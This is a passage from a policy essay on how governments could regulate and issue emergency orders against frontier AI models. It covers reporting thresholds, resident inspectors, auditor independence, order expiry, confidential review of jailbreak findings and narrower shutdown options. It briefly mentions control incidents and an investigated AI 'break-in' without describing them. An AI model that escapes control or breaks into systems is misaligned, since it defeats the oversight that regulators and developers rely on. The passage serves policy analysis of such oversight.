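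Another reply is to set different thresholds for different actions. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad reporting duties where the burden is light and narrow ones where it is heavy. They would let companies send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident. Orders could follow the same principle. A control incident could require a report within two days and allow an inspector in, stronger evidence could permit a short restriction, and only a formal finding could keep a model off the market. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls it a visibility bill because it mainly requires companies to disclose information, and most of its reporting triggers apply even if no harm has occurred. Putting disclosure before restrictions seems right, since officials are more likely to choose a good remedy if they have already heard about smaller failures.

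Trigger thresholds also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

### Companies hold the evidence

New York could test food for EDB without the manufacturer's help, but a government can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides access, and it can't reconstruct what an agent did without the company's logs.

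Nuclear regulators used resident inspectors, an approach that may be easier to copy for AI than it sounds. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Ten inspectors at each laboratory would make about 50 people, slightly more than the roughly 40 who worked in the European Commission's AI safety unit in September. But governments would struggle to match the companies' salaries, and inspectors who spend years inside a company may come to see problems as its staff do.

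Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Newsom's experts suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. The FRONTIER Act would still let companies choose, but it would require auditors to prove they are independent of the industry and would let officials revoke their licences.

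Companies that give investigators access may still not be candid with them. As Hoefer points out, a useful report explains what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. California sued OpenAI over the break-in less than three months after METR published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. The state may well be right to sue, but the suit could make other companies less candid. The NTSB's conclusions can't be used in such lawsuits, though plaintiffs can still find their own evidence. None of the American bills creates an AI investigator with the same protection.

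### Models change, and orders can outlast their reasons

Britain took more than two years to reassess its ban on beef from older cattle, and the cattle changed little over that period. An AI company can retrain a model, add a classifier or release a successor in the same time, so an assessment that slow may describe a product that no longer exists. Anthropic had a new safeguard ready within weeks of the June order.

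Expiry dates suit a fast-moving subject like AI because they make officials look at the current model. The FRONTIER Act is also meant to stop companies from escaping an order by renaming a product. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

If an order has an expiry date, a dangerous model could return because nobody finished the paperwork. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar flaw in a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's AI testers to evaluate models before release. If the testers missed the deadline, the company could release its model anyway, so the requirement would depend on the testers having enough staff. Similarly, a 45-day order would expire too early if it took 60 days to test the model. Lawmakers could allow one short extension when a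 company had withheld access, which would give the company a reason to cooperate.

Expiry also doesn't help when anyone can download a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Officials can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but copies on other people's computers will keep running.

### Secret findings and worldwide orders

Fully public evidence is the arrangement hardest to apply to AI emergencies. The Food Standards Agency could debate its beef estimates in public because nobody could use them to make cattle ill, but a description of a working jailbreak or a broken encryption method could help attackers immediately.

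Confidential review can replace some public scrutiny. In December 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency checked the cryptography finding without publishing the method, so outsiders could learn that a second group of specialists agreed. The FRONTIER Act would let the government redact published orders but require it to describe what it had removed and why. The government would publish only final orders. Congress would receive provisional ones within three days, but the public might never see them. A better rule would require the government to publish a short notice at once, naming the type of danger and who had assessed it, and to release the technical details after companies had repaired the weakness.

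Officials can hide a weak case more easily when only the reviewers can see it, so the choice of reviewers matters more. At least one should come from outside the department that wants to issue the order. Allied governments could also supply reviewers. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

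Such agreements would also help when an order affects people in other countries. The June order took Fable 5 away from users in every country, whereas Japan's evacuation orders applied only locally. Foreign hospitals and companies had no say in the decision and could challenge it only in American courts. Europe's food alert system immediately notifies other governments when one of them withdraws a product. AI has no equivalent system, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills and foreign rules already converge on several duties, including safety frameworks and risk assessments. That overlap could make it easier to share evidence.

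Narrower orders would prevent some of this harm. The Kill Switch Act lists intermediate steps such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. It also directs officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An order would require the company to warn users as far as practicable. If Anthropic could have switched users from Fable 5 to an older model, many would have kept a working service, though a somewhat worse one. Companies would need to prepare the older version and test the switch before an emergency, which is another reason to ask them to demonstrate shutdowns in advance.
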